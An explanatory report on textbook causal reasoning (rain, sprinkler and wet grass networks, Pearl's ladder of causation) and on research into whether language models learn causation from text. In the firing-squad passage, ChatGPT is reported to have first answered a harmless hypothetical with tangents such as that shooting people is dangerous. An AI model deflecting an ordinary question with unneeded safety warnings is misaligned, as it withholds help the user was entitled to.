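# Language models on textbook causal problems: rain, sprinklers, wet grass and the limits of reasoning from text

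## The rain and sprinkler network

Causal reasoning means working out what causes what, and what an action would change. Textbooks in statistics and artificial intelligence teach it with very small examples. In the best known of these, either rain or a lawn sprinkler can wet the grass. Given a few probabilities, a student can calculate how likely it is that it rained if the grass is wet, or how likely the grass is to be wet if somebody turns the sprinkler on.

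Researchers now give the same kind of problem to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. That text includes textbooks and their worked solutions, so a right answer from a language model is harder to interpret than one from a student. Judging the models' answers requires knowing the correct answers and how they are derived, which takes some probability theory but only school arithmetic.

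Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, whose work underlies much of modern causal inference, used the sprinkler example in *Embracing Causality in Formal Reasoning* (1987) to expose a flaw in the rule-based reasoning programs of the time. A program with the rules "if the sprinkler was on, the grass is wet" and "if the grass is wet, it rained" would conclude from a running sprinkler that it rained. Pearl's remedy was to label each rule as causal or evidential, and to bar the program from applying an evidential rule to a belief derived only from a causal rule. The program can still infer from cold, shiny grass that the grass is wet and therefore that it rained. From a running sprinkler, it expects wet grass and wet shoes but does not infer rain. Pearl also observed that two causes of the same effect compete, whereas two effects of the same cause support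 each other.

Pearl (2009) gives a larger version in *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, the opening chapter of his book on causality. Its five variables are the season, whether it rains, whether the sprinkler is on, whether the pavement is wet and whether it is slippery.

### Graphs and tables

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects and never form a loop. In Pearl's five-variable graph, the season has arrows to rain and to the sprinkler, rain and the sprinkler each have an arrow to wet pavement, and wet pavement has an arrow to slippery pavement. A variable's direct causes are its parents, and all the variables that can be reached by following arrows from it are its descendants. A missing arrow means that one variable has no direct effect on another. For example, there is no arrow from the season to slippery pavement, because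 the season affects slipperiness only through whether the pavement is wet.

A Bayesian network is a loop-free directed graph together with a table for each variable, which contains the variable's probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. To find the probability of one complete state of affairs, multiply one entry from each table:

P(season, rain, sprinkler, wet, slippery) = P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet)

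The upright bar means "given", and the product is called the factorisation of the network. Four seasons and four yes-or-no variables give 64 possible states. Listing their probabilities would take 63 numbers, because they add up to 1, which fixes the last one. The five small tables take 17. Any other probability can be calculated from the product by adding up the probabilities of the states that match both the question and the evidence, then dividing by the total for all states that match the evidence. This sum can become unmanageable in big networks, but it can be done by hand for three yes-or-no variables, which have eight states.

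The saving depends on independence. Two variables are independent if learning one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. They are conditionally independent given a third variable if this holds once the third is known. In a Bayesian network, every variable is conditionally independent of its non-descendants given its parents, which is called the Markov condition.

Three small patterns do most of the work:

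- In a chain, such as rain → wet → slippery, the two ends are related, but someone who already knows that the pavement is wet learns nothing more about slipperiness from hearing that it rained.
- A common cause, such as rain ← season → sprinkler, relates its two effects to each other, and knowing the season removes the relation. A common cause that makes two variables correlate, whether or not one also affects the other, is a confounder.
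- A common effect, or collider, such as rain → wet ← sprinkler, behaves the opposite way. Its causes can start out independent, and they become dependent once somebody observes the effect or anything downstream of it, slippery pavement included.

The common effect is the pattern that people find odd. Pearl's example is a graduate school that admits applicants with either high grades or special musical talent. Even if the two traits are unrelated in the population, they correlate negatively among the school's students, because a student with poor grades must have been admitted for musical talent. Statisticians call this selection bias or Berkson's paradox.

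The season graph also shows that independence is less stable than causation. Rain and the sprinkler are dependent at first, since the season influences both. They are independent for someone who knows the season, and dependent again if that person then notices wet pavement. *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models* points out that in all three cases, turning the sprinkler on would not affect the rain.

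### Version A: independent causes

From here on, this report uses two three-variable versions of the network with numerical probabilities. In each, the grass is wet with probability 0.99 after both rain and sprinkler, 0.9 after the sprinkler only, 0.8 after rain only, and 0 after neither.

In Version A, the graph is rain → wet ← sprinkler, with P(rain) = 0.2 and P(sprinkler on) = 0.3. Version B adds an arrow from rain to the sprinkler. P(rain) is still 0.2, but the sprinkler comes on with probability 0.01 if it rains and 0.4 if it does not. The table lists the resulting probabilities.

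| Rain | Sprinkler | Chance of wet grass | A: this combination | A: combination and wet | B: this combination | B: combination and wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | on | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.0594 | 0.002 | 0.00198 |
| yes | off | 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.1120 | 0.198 | 0.15840 |
| no | on | 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.2160 | 0.320 | 0.28800 |
| no | off | 0 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.480 | 0 |
| Total | | | 1 | 0.3874 | 1 | 0.44838 |

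Take Version A first. Someone looks out of the window and sees wet grass. The probability of rain is now the share of wet-grass days that were rainy:

P(rain | wet) = (0.0594 + 0.1120) / 0.3874 ≈ 0.44

Wet grass has more than doubled the probability of rain, from 0.2. Then a neighbour mentions that the sprinkler was on. Only the two rows with a running sprinkler still count:

P(rain | wet, sprinkler on) = 0.0594 / (0.0594 + 0.2160) ≈ 0.22

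This fall is called explaining away. Once an effect is certain, learning that one cause was present lowers the probability of the other, because the known cause already accounts for the effect. The probability of rain stays slightly above 0.2, since wet grass is a little more likely with both rain and the sprinkler (0.99) than with the sprinkler alone (0.9). The ratio of these two probabilities, 1.1, raises the odds of rain from 0.25 to 0.275, a probability of 0.216. If the neighbour had said that the sprinkler was off, rain would have been certain, because nothing else wets the grass in this network.

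All of this depends on having seen the grass. If the neighbour reports a running sprinkler to someone who has not looked outside, the probability of rain in Version A remains 0.2. Lowering it would be a Markov violation, psychologists' term for the common mistake of letting one cause change the estimate of another when the graph makes the two independent.

### Version B: a sprinkler that responds to rain

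Version B is the one most readers will have seen online. Its sprinkler and grass tables appear as a few lines of code on the programming site notebook.community. Pearl (2011), in *Bayesian Networks*, describes the same change to the season network, adding a link from rain to sprinkler and revising the sprinkler's table to represent a policy of turning the sprinkler off when it rains.

The calculation runs exactly as before, with the right-hand columns:

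P(rain | wet) = (0.00198 + 0.15840) / 0.44838 ≈ 0.358

The answer for Version B is lower than Version A's 0.442, even though rain is just as common and wets the grass just as well. The sprinkler in Version B runs almost entirely on dry days, so the grass is wet on more days without rain.

The two versions differ more on a simpler question, which is whether rain is less likely when the sprinkler is on. In Version A it is not. In Version B the probability of rain drops from 0.2 to about 0.006, because the sprinkler is on with probability 0.322, while the probability that it is on and it is raining is only 0.002. The question is worded the same way in both cases, so it has no single correct answer unless the test also states the graph.

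The most famous question about the sprinkler network, how probable rain is given wet grass, has at least three right answers because different versions of the problem are in circulation. A textbook exercise, *Causal reasoning in the sprinkler network*, makes cloudy weather a common cause of rain and the sprinkler. Clouds occur half the time. They raise the probability of rain from 0.2 to 0.8 and lower that of the sprinkler from 0.5 to 0.1, and either cause alone wets the grass with probability 0.9. A test script in the code repository of GeneNetwork, a genetics software project, has answers that match these probabilities, with 0.708 for rain given wet grass and 0.1945 for the sprinkler given wet grass and rain.

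| Quantity | Version A | Version B | Cloudy version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Rain, given sprinkler on | 0.2 | 0.006 | 0.3 |
| Rain, given wet grass | 0.442 | 0.358 | 0.708 |
| Rain, given wet grass and sprinkler on | 0.216 | 0.007 | 0.320 |
| Wet grass, given sprinkler on | 0.918 | 0.901 | 0.927 |
| Wet grass, if someone turns the sprinkler on | 0.918 | 0.918 | 0.945 |

### Seeing and doing

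The last two rows of that table differ in Version B and in the cloudy version. Finding the sprinkler on is an observation, while turning it on is an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside. Pearl writes this as do(sprinkler on).

To calculate the result of an intervention, one deletes every arrow that points into the variable, fixes the variable at its new value, and leaves all the other tables unchanged. In the product formula, this means dropping the variable's own factor. The arrows are deleted because whatever used to control the sprinkler, such as a timer or a householder watching the sky, has no effect on it while someone is controlling it by hand.

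For Version B the two calculations are:

P(wet | sprinkler on) = (0.00198 + 0.28800) / 0.322 ≈ 0.901

P(wet | do(sprinkler on)) = 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.918

Both probabilities are averages of the same two entries, 0.99 for a rainy day and 0.9 for a dry one, with different weights. When the sprinkler happens to be on, the day is dry 99.4% of the time, but when a person switches it on on a random day, the probability of rain is the usual 0.2. Deleting the arrow from rain to sprinkler turns Version B into Version A, which is why 0.918 appears in both columns.

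The gap between observing and intervening grows from 0.017 to 0.091 when we measure the sprinkler's effect by comparing days with it on and off. In Version B, an observer sees wet grass with probability 0.901 when the sprinkler is on and 0.234 when it is off, a difference of 0.667. Switching the sprinkler on or off by hand gives 0.918 and 0.16, a difference of 0.758. Observation understates the sprinkler's effect because rain, a confounder, wets the grass on days when the sprinkler tends to be off.

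The remedy, which statisticians call adjusting for rain, is to estimate the effect separately for rainy and dry days and then average the two, weighted by the overall frequency of rain. Pearl (2019), in *Probabilistic Reasoning*, a section for Stuart Russell's textbook on artificial intelligence, shows that in the season network an analyst without records of the season can adjust for rain instead. The only indirect route from the sprinkler to the slippery pavement goes back to the season and then through rain, so adjusting for rain blocks it.

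Intuition and formula agree most visibly when someone intervenes on an effect. Suppose someone wets the grass with a hose. The rule deletes the arrows from rain and sprinkler to the grass, so P(rain | do(wet)) stays at 0.2, whereas merely seeing wet grass in Version B would raise it to 0.358. In the cloudy exercise, the probability that the sprinkler is on likewise stays at 0.3 whether somebody makes the grass wet or dry. Seeding the clouds lowers it to 0.1, because the sprinkler is downstream of the weather. Pearl (2014), in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*, calls this "the difference between seeing and doing". A person who sees the sprinkler on may infer a dry season, but not if they turned it on themselves.

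### What would have happened

A third kind of question, called a counterfactual, is about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Suppose the sprinkler ran yesterday, no rain fell, and the grass stayed dry. According to the table, the grass stays dry one time in ten under those conditions. Even a causal graph with complete tables can leave open whether the grass would have been wet if it had rained instead, with the sprinkler off.

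The table gives a 0.8 probability of wet grass when it rains and the sprinkler is off, but this applies to a randomly chosen day of that kind. Yesterday was unusual because something kept the grass dry while water was falling on it. Whether the same thing would have kept the grass dry in the rain depends on how the wetting works, and quite different mechanisms fit the numbers in the table.

One mechanism that fits the table depends on how dry the soil is. Dryness varies from day to day between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The sprinkler alone wets the grass if dryness is below 0.9, rain alone if it is below 0.8, and the two together if it is below 0.99. In a second mechanism, a blocked nozzle stops the sprinkler from wetting the grass on 10% of days, and independently of that the rain is too light on 20% of days. When neither source would be enough alone, the two together still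 wet the grass half the time. The probability of wet grass with both rain and sprinkler is then 0.98 + 0.01 = 0.99, so this mechanism also reproduces every entry in the table.

The two mechanisms give different probabilities that rain alone would have wet the grass yesterday, when the sprinkler ran and the grass stayed dry. If thirst determines the outcome, yesterday's thirst was 0.9 or more, so rain would have failed too and the probability is 0. If the nozzle was blocked, the dry grass has no bearing on whether rain would have worked, and the probability is 0.8. No amount of weather records or experiments with the switch could show which mechanism is correct, because both produce the same records and the same experimental results.

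*Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models* divides the procedure behind these two answers into three steps. Abduction uses the evidence to update beliefs about the hidden background factors (the thirst, the nozzle). Action changes the model to fit the supposition, here rain on and sprinkler off. Prediction then calculates the outcome with the updated background. Abduction needs equations that determine each variable from its parents and the background factors, and probability tables do not contain these equations. Pearl gives the example of a drug trial in which half the patients die, with or without the treatment. The drug may do nothing, or it may kill half the patients and save the other half. The chance that a treated patient who died would have recovered without the drug is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

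Pearl ranks the three kinds of question by how much knowledge they demand, and the ranking has become known as the ladder of causation:

- Association: what does seeing one thing imply about another? The joint probabilities are enough.
- Intervention: what happens if someone acts? This takes a causal graph as well.
- Counterfactual: what would have happened otherwise? This takes some knowledge of the mechanisms.

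Pearl has argued that a purely statistical system cannot even express questions about interventions or counterfactuals, the upper two rungs of his ladder of causation. This argument bears directly on language models, which are trained to predict text.

### When the arrows are not causes

Every arrow so far has stood for a cause, but the definition of a Bayesian network doesn't require this. The smallest example, from Pearl's textbook section, is a network with one arrow from fire to smoke. Reversing the arrow and recalculating the tables with Bayes' rule gives a network with exactly the same joint probabilities. We know that clearing the smoke will not put out the fire, but we can't work that out from the probabilities alone.

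The same trick works on Version B. The backward network has arrows from wet grass to the sprinkler, from wet grass to rain, and from the sprinkler to rain. Its tables give wet grass a probability of 0.448, the sprinkler a probability of 0.647 when the grass is wet, and so on. This network matches the original on all eight states, and so on every question about observations. Read as a causal graph, however, it implies that hosing the lawn raises the probability of rain to 0.358. It is not causal by the definition in the textbook chapter *Probabilistic Causal Models*, which requires each variable's probabilities to be the same whether its parents took their values naturally or somebody set them.

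Thomas Verma and Pearl proved that data cannot distinguish two graphs, because both fit the same probability distributions, if and only if the graphs join the same pairs of variables and have the same unshielded common effects. An unshielded common effect is a variable where arrows from two causes meet and no arrow joins the causes. In Version A, wet grass is an unshielded common effect, and it would stop being one if either arrow were reversed. In Version B, the arrow from rain to sprinkler joins the two causes, so the three arrows can be redirected in any way that creates no loop, and the graph will fit equally well.

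Even Version A's probabilities do not identify it uniquely, because the backward triangle can reproduce them. But the triangle needs seven numbers where Version A needs six, and those numbers must be balanced so that rain and sprinkler come out independent. Programs that search data for causal structure therefore need extra assumptions. Pearl names two. Minimality is a preference for the more specific and more easily refuted graph, and stability is the expectation that independences do not depend on a coincidental balance of numbers.

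### Three routes to a right answer

A language model could reach a correct answer to a sprinkler question in at least three ways, and a reader cannot tell from the answer alone which one it used.

Causal knowledge consists of facts about what causes what, which a model may recall from its training text. For example, rain wets grass, wet grass does not cause rain, and few people water the lawn in a downpour. These facts are enough to answer "Will hosing the lawn make it rain?"

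Another method is formal causal inference, which derives the answer from a stated graph and stated probabilities or independences. The names of the variables don't matter, so it would work equally well if rain were called "zup", the sprinkler "blick" and the wet grass "fenk".

The remaining possibility is that the model relies on a surface pattern. Version B and its answer of 0.358 appear on many web pages, so a model could complete the problem as it would a familiar quotation. It could also follow a looser pattern and answer "less likely" whenever a question mentions a second cause.

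Small changes to the problem can distinguish memorised answers, general causal knowledge and inference from the stated graph. If the probability of rain in Version B is raised from 0.2 to 0.3, the probability of rain given wet grass becomes 0.488, so a memorised answer of 0.358 is wrong. Replacing the names with invented words prevents a model from using what it has absorbed about gardens. If the names stay the same but the graph changes, a model that relies on that knowledge will still say that a running sprinkler makes rain less likely, which is right for Version B and wrong for Version A. Only a model that reasons from the stated graph will answer correctly for both versions.

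A model can also combine these routes in a single answer. It might recognise the sprinkler problem from its wording, retrieve the standard formula, and then do the arithmetic correctly on numbers it has not seen before.

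## Whether text can teach cause and effect

Pearl argues against purely statistical systems on the grounds that the effects of interventions cannot be worked out from observations alone. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he gives the example of a shop that wants to know what will happen if it doubles a price. The shop cannot tell from its sales records, because customers may behave differently once the price changes.

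*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proved a general version of this claim, the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which also covers the step from experiments to counterfactuals. Whether the theorem applies to language models depends on what their training text contains, and Pearl changed his mind on that point in 2023.

### Two models that fit the same records

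In one example, half of all patients take a treatment and half recover. Treatment and recovery are unrelated in the records, so each of the four combinations makes up a quarter of the patients. The simplest explanation is that the treatment does nothing, as if one coin flip decided who takes it and a separate flip decided who recovers.

A second causal model gives exactly the same records. It has four equally common types of patient:

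| Type of patient | Takes the treatment unprompted | Recovers, according to the records | Would recover if a doctor treated everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers regardless, likes treatment | yes | yes | yes |
| Recovers regardless, avoids treatment | no | yes | yes |
| Needs the treatment, avoids it | no | no | yes |
| Beyond help, takes the treatment | yes | no | no |

The second and third columns contain every combination once, so the records again show four equal groups. But if a doctor treated everyone, three quarters would recover, compared with half in the coin-flip model. The only patients who would benefit from the treatment are those who never take it, so the records do not show the benefit. A larger sample would not distinguish the two models, because both predict the same frequencies.

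Reversible graphs, like the backward version of the sprinkler network, raise the same problem. Bareinboim and colleagues use a chain of three yes-or-no variables, each an unreliable copy of the one before, which fits the same probabilities whether its arrows point forwards or backwards. If each copy is wrong 10% of the time, setting the first variable to "yes" makes the last one "yes" with probability 0.82 in the forward chain (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and 0.5 in the backward one.

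### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies to systems with finitely many variables, each with finitely many possible values. A function determines each variable's value from some of the other variables and from hidden background factors, and the dependencies form no loops. The functions can otherwise take any form, and one hidden factor may influence several variables.

Under these conditions, every causal model has an alternative that produces the same observations but different effects of interventions. The effects of interventions generally don't determine counterfactuals either, but there are exceptions. For instance, if one variable always copies a coin flip, experiments do determine the counterfactuals. Such exceptions have measure zero, which means that a causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability zero of being one.

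More computing power does not remove the limit. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) showed that causal models built from neural networks can reproduce the answers of any causal model on all three rungs. The same theorem still applies to them, because a network that can represent the right model can also represent wrong ones that fit the observations equally well.

The theorem implies that answering a question on one rung requires knowledge from that rung or a higher one. That knowledge may be an assumption. In Version B of the sprinkler network, for example, weather records and a causal graph were enough to work out the effect of turning the sprinkler on. Bareinboim and colleagues warn in a footnote against reading the theorem as a general impossibility result. The theorem would rule out causal answers from a language model only if the model's training text contained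 nothing but observations and nobody had built in further assumptions.

### Pearl and the firing squad

Pearl's favourite test case comes from *The Book of Why* (2018), which he wrote with the science journalist Dana Mackenzie. A court orders an execution, a captain signals, and two obedient soldiers fire. Either shot alone would kill the prisoner. The story is part of what Pearl calls the mini-Turing test, in which a machine must answer causal questions about a simple story as well as a three-year-old could.

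If the prisoner is dead, he would have died even if the first soldier had held his fire. His death shows that the captain gave the signal, and changing only the first soldier's shot leaves that signal in place, so the second soldier still fires. Records of real executions would be little help in working this out, because the two soldiers always fire together and no record shows what happens when only one does.

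*Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023) is an interview with Pearl in the September issue of *Amstat News*, the magazine of the American Statistical Association. Pearl had asked ChatGPT whether a prisoner facing two soldiers would still have died if the first had not fired. ChatGPT initially went off on tangents, such as that shooting people is dangerous. With more prompting, it answered that the second soldier could still have killed the prisoner, assuming he had received and obeyed the same signal. Eventually it gave what Pearl called "an A+ answer", which was that the prisoner would still be dead if each soldier always fires on the signal and one shot is enough. It correctly identified this as overdetermination, in which an effect has more than one sufficient cause.

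Pearl said that he had to reconsider his proof. He had overlooked that the training text could contain causal information, which a program could cite without seeing the underlying data. When Mackenzie asked whether current AI was still on the first rung, he replied that the restrictions of the ladder no longer held, because "text may contain information on levels two and three". He compared this to learning from teachers who cannot experiment and who themselves learned from books. He added that a system trained on data from actual firing squads could not even understand the question.

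Despite this concession, he said that ChatGPT has no causal model of its own and no structure into which it could fit new knowledge. He predicted that it would need prompting from scratch for a story about inoculations with the same causal structure, saying "It won't generalize," but he reported no trial of that story. A person would also need the new story described, so the useful test is whether ChatGPT would need as much coaching the second time.

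The firing-squad trial is weak evidence for either side. The story and its solution had been in print for five years, so both may well have been in ChatGPT's training data. ChatGPT's final answer also begins by referring to "additional information", which suggests that Pearl had already supplied the premises that determine the answer.

Training on text undermines the old argument even if language models understand nothing. Tiehen's *Passing Pearl's Mini-Turing Test* points out that although causal relations may be unobservable, the words "cause" and "would have" can be observed in training text just as the word "red" can. A system limited to association can therefore learn which answers tend to follow which stories. Tiehen expects language models to pass the mini-Turing test eventually and considers this a flaw in the test, because their success would depend entirely on people who had acted,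 imagined alternatives and written about both.

### Causal parrots

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) developed the same observation into a theory of what language models do in *Causal Parrots*. Their first example is that air temperature falls with altitude. A scientist could establish this causal relation from measurements at many places, while a language model can get it from Wikipedia. The model learns to predict the Wikipedia sentence like any other text, but the sentence states a causal fact. Zečević and colleagues call this a loophole in the Causal Hierarchy Theorem.

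A country's chocolate consumption has a well-known correlation of 0.79 with its number of Nobel laureates per head, and national wealth is a plausible confounder. In a simplified version, three fair coins represent wealth and two independent factors. A country eats a lot of chocolate if it is rich and the second coin lands heads, and it has many laureates if it is rich and the third coin lands heads. A quarter of all countries then have many laureates, compared with half of those that eat a lot of chocolate. If every country were made to eat a lot of chocolate, the share with many laureates would still be a quarter.

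A second causal model could have a single variable, the causal graph of the first, much as an encyclopedia might describe it. Someone who observes that variable learns that chocolate does not cause prizes, and can conclude that the intervention would leave the probability at a quarter. Zečević and colleagues call the second model "meta" because its observational distribution answers interventional questions about the first. In this way, observing text alone can supply knowledge from the second rung.

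The calculation also needed the figure of one quarter, which the graph does not contain. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) states more generally that even with correct causal assumptions, a model whose observational probabilities are wrong is not guaranteed to answer questions about interventions or counterfactuals correctly. A language model may be trained on many statements that sprinklers wet grass and still give unreliable estimates of how often they do. Textbook problems avoid this difficulty by supplying the numbers.

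Zečević and colleagues build on the notion of a meta model to conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only because its training text contained the fact and giving that answer minimised its training error. The model would then be a "causal parrot". It should do well on causal facts that appear often in its training text, repeat errors that are common there, and have no basis for an answer when the fact is absent. Fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples, would only give it more facts to recite.

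This claim is much stronger than the claim that the loophole exists. Zečević and colleagues write that proving it would take three steps: identifying the meta model behind the training text, showing that the stated facts are the best answers under the training objective, and showing that language models give those answers. They consider the first two steps infeasible or nearly so, and tested only the third, partly by asking models to reproduce known causal graphs.

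Some later evidence fits the conjecture. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) cites CausalProbe-2024, a test by Chi and colleagues that draws causal questions from news the models had not seen in training. Even the best models did markedly worse on it. But the models may also have lacked background facts that any reasoner would need to answer these questions, so the drop does not show that they had been reciting before.

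Other evidence, from *Causal Parrots* itself, fits the conjecture poorly. Zečević and colleagues gave models short causal chains made of the invented words "Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg". GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, got none of the six questions right, while GPT-4 got all six. GPT-4 is unlikely to have recited these answers, since the facts existed only in the prompt. The training text probably does contain the rule for linking two causal statements. But a model that has learned a rule can apply it to new facts, so a defender who explains GPT-4's success this way can no longer use the conjecture to predict failure on new facts. The test had only six easy questions, so it does not show how far such rules extend.

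### Learning from reports of experiments

Pearl's old argument and the parrots argument both assume that text is mainly a collection of causal facts people have already worked out. But text also contains reports of experiments, in which someone changed one thing and wrote down what happened. A reader of these reports learns from interventional data, though passively.

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues asked whether an agent could learn to be a scientist by reading only a textbook of past experiments. They tested this kind of passive learning with a neural network trained only to imitate an expert's actions. The expert worked on thousands of small systems of five variables, A to E, each with a different causal graph and different causal strengths. In each system, the expert first intervened on every variable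 in turn, then chose the best intervention for raising a particular one.

In the training records, D never influenced E, even indirectly. Lampinen and colleagues then gave the network systems in which the strongest influence on E ran through D, and let it run experiments. It found the new link, used it, and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices were closer to the expert's than to those of simple rules, such as repeating whichever action had raised the target most, or of strategies based on correlations. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, also applied experimentation strategies to new cases after seeing a few worked examples with explanations.

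This refutes the idea that passive training limits a learner to causal links it has already seen. But the result depends on the learner being able to intervene at test time, and follow-up experiments confirmed that observation alone was not enough. A chatbot given a sprinkler problem cannot intervene by turning on the sprinkler, so it has to work from the graph and the numbers in the question.

Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, argues that ordinary training on text already resembles experimentation. In the method of difference, an investigator varies one circumstance and checks whether the outcome changes. Pietsch treats the preceding words as the circumstances and the next word as the outcome, with a huge corpus supplying the variation. This may describe how a model learns which words affect the next one. But no one varies the words in a corpus independently of everything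 else, so it can still contain confounded patterns. Pietsch himself says that the match between causal relations in text and those in the world depends on well-chosen training text.

### A small network trained on artificial text

In *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction* (2025), Butkus and Kriegeskorte ran the most direct test of whether next-word prediction can produce a causal model. They invented a tiny language, used known causal models to generate text in it, and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, to predict the next symbol.

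Each causal model had four variables in a fixed order. Every variable was the sum of a constant, random noise from a bell curve, and the earlier variables multiplied by weights. Each constant and weight was −1, 0 or 1. With four constants and six weights (one for each pair of variables), there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 of these linear Gaussian models. Butkus and Kriegeskorte gave each one a four-letter name.

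The training text consisted of two kinds of line. A DATA line named a causal model, listed up to two interventions, and recorded one noisy set of resulting values. An INFERENCE line named a causal model, listed one or two observations and up to two interventions, and gave the correct counterfactual mean and standard deviation for each variable. For example, if the second variable equals the first plus 1 plus noise, and the observed values are 2 for the first and 3.2 for the second, the noise must have been 0.2. If the first variable had been −1, the second would have been −1 + 1 + 0.2 = 0.2.

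For 1,000 randomly chosen causal models, the training data included only DATA lines, which gave noisy experimental results but no solved counterfactuals. For the others, each of the 300 training passes included ten lines of each kind per causal model, about 1.2 million lines in total. Butkus and Kriegeskorte then posed 10,000 counterfactual questions and compared the network with a baseline that always gave the average answer.

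| Training text for the causal model | Network's error in the mean | Baseline's error in the mean | Network's error in the standard deviation | Baseline's error in the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments and solved counterfactuals | 0.017 | 2.340 | 0.000 | 0.153 |
| Experiments only | 0.016 | 2.237 | 0.001 | 0.156 |

The answers came in steps of 0.1, so an average error of 0.016 is close to perfect. The network did as well on the 1,000 causal models without solved counterfactuals as on the rest. It cannot have memorised those answers, so it must have worked out the relations from the experimental results and applied a method of counterfactual inference that it had learned on other causal models.

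Butkus and Kriegeskorte also looked for the causal model inside the network. They trained linear decoders to predict each of the ten numbers from the network's internal activations just after it had read a four-letter name. Guessing would be right a third of the time. On 1,000 causal models held out from the decoders' training, accuracy in the seventh of the twelve layers ranged from 45% to 100%. The decoder for the first variable's constant was always right in that layer, but the decoder for the last variable's constant never exceeded 50% accuracy in any layer. Since the network's answers were almost perfect, it must hold some of this information in a form or place that these decoders miss.

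Butkus and Kriegeskorte also changed the activations to test whether the network used them. In the published example, they adjusted the third layer's activations until the decoder's output showed an arrow from the first variable to the second where there had been none. The network's answers changed to those that would be correct with that arrow. This is better evidence of an internal causal model than decoding alone, although the decoder for that arrow was right only 40% of the time in the third layer.

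This is all consistent with the Causal Hierarchy Theorem. The DATA lines report interventions, so the training text already contains second-rung knowledge. The step to counterfactuals is possible because every causal model has the same additive form, whereas the theorem allows any functions. The fixed order also means that the network never had to learn which way an arrow points, which is often the hardest part of causal discovery.

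The experiment refutes the claim that training on prediction cannot produce a usable causal model. Butkus and Kriegeskorte conclude that statistical prediction "may be sufficient" for such models to emerge. This remains only a possibility for a commercial language model, because no library contains descriptions of thousands of experiments on every system, a unique name for each system, and solved counterfactuals for tens of thousands of other systems in identical notation.

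### When observations and experiments conflict

Ordinary text also mixes experimental results with misleading correlations. Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, built artificial systems in which raising one variable, X, raises another, Y, but a hidden confounder makes the two correlate negatively. A small transformer read four records from such a system and predicted Y for several settings of X. Unlike Butkus and Kriegeskorte's network, it could not look up a familiar system by name, so it had to rely on the records.

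Increasing the share of interventional examples in training from zero to 100% did not improve the predicted direction of the effect when the four records were observations. The predicted effect grew larger but kept the wrong sign. Xun then trained networks entirely on interventional questions and varied the kind of record that came with them, testing each network on the same 50 systems:

| Records given with the question | Correct direction | No clear effect | Reversed direction |
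|---|---|---|---|
| Four observations | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Two observations, two experiments | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Four experiments | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The first row is not very surprising, because observations with a hidden confounder do not determine the direction. The networks in the second row had experimental results and still followed the correlation in 19 systems. Doubling the number of experiments did not fix this, but with the observations deleted, the same network got the direction right in 7 of 9 systems. It had learned to use experiments but failed to do so when the records also contained a contrary correlation. A network with 0.93 billion parameters showed the same pattern, reversing the direction in about 32% of systems with mixed records and 6% with experiments alone.

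## Trying textbook examples by hand

Anyone with access to a chatbot can test it on the sprinkler network. The simplest method is to rebuild the network from the chatbot's answers to about a dozen questions and check whether those answers are consistent with each other.

### Rebuilding the network from a model's answers

1. Describe the variables and ask which ones directly cause which. Mention anything that settles the graph, such as a sprinkler that runs on a timer whatever the weather.
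2. Ask for every probability in the tables. The graph of Version A needs six.
3. Calculate the answers to some further questions from those six numbers, such as how probable rain is given wet grass.
4. Ask the model the same further questions directly, each in a new conversation, and compare.

The new conversations matter because a model that can see its earlier replies may calculate its answer from them. It also helps to ask each question several times in different words, since replies vary and a single discrepancy may be noise.

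The replies in this example are invented. Asked about a lawn whose sprinkler runs on a timer, the model correctly draws arrows from rain and from the sprinkler to wet grass, and no arrow between rain and the sprinkler. It gives rain a probability of 0.3 and a running sprinkler 0.4. It gives wet grass a probability of 0.95 after both, 0.9 after either one alone, and 0.05 after neither.

| Question | Calculated from the six replies | Invented direct answer |
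|---|---|---|
| Wet grass | 0.549 | 0.5 |
| Rain, given wet grass | 0.503 | 0.7 |
| Rain, given wet grass and sprinkler on | 0.311 | 0.3 |
| Rain, given sprinkler on | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Rain, if someone hoses the grass | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Each direct answer looks reasonable by itself, but no graph is consistent with all three. If the grass is wet on half of all days and 70% of those days are rainy, then rain and wet grass occur together on 35% of days, yet the model's answer for the overall chance of rain was only 30%.

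The fourth row is a Markov violation. The model's answer may reflect an ordinary garden, where people leave the sprinkler off in the rain, although the graph it had just drawn has no arrow from rain to sprinkler. It handles the hose correctly, so its causal knowledge is fine. A model can name the right arrows, an ability that researchers have tested separately, and still give numbers that are inconsistent with them.

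This procedure measures whether a model's probabilities are coherent, not whether they are accurate. The example doesn't say where the lawn is, so nobody knows how often it rains there. A model that gave rain a probability of 0.9 would pass if its other probabilities were consistent with that.

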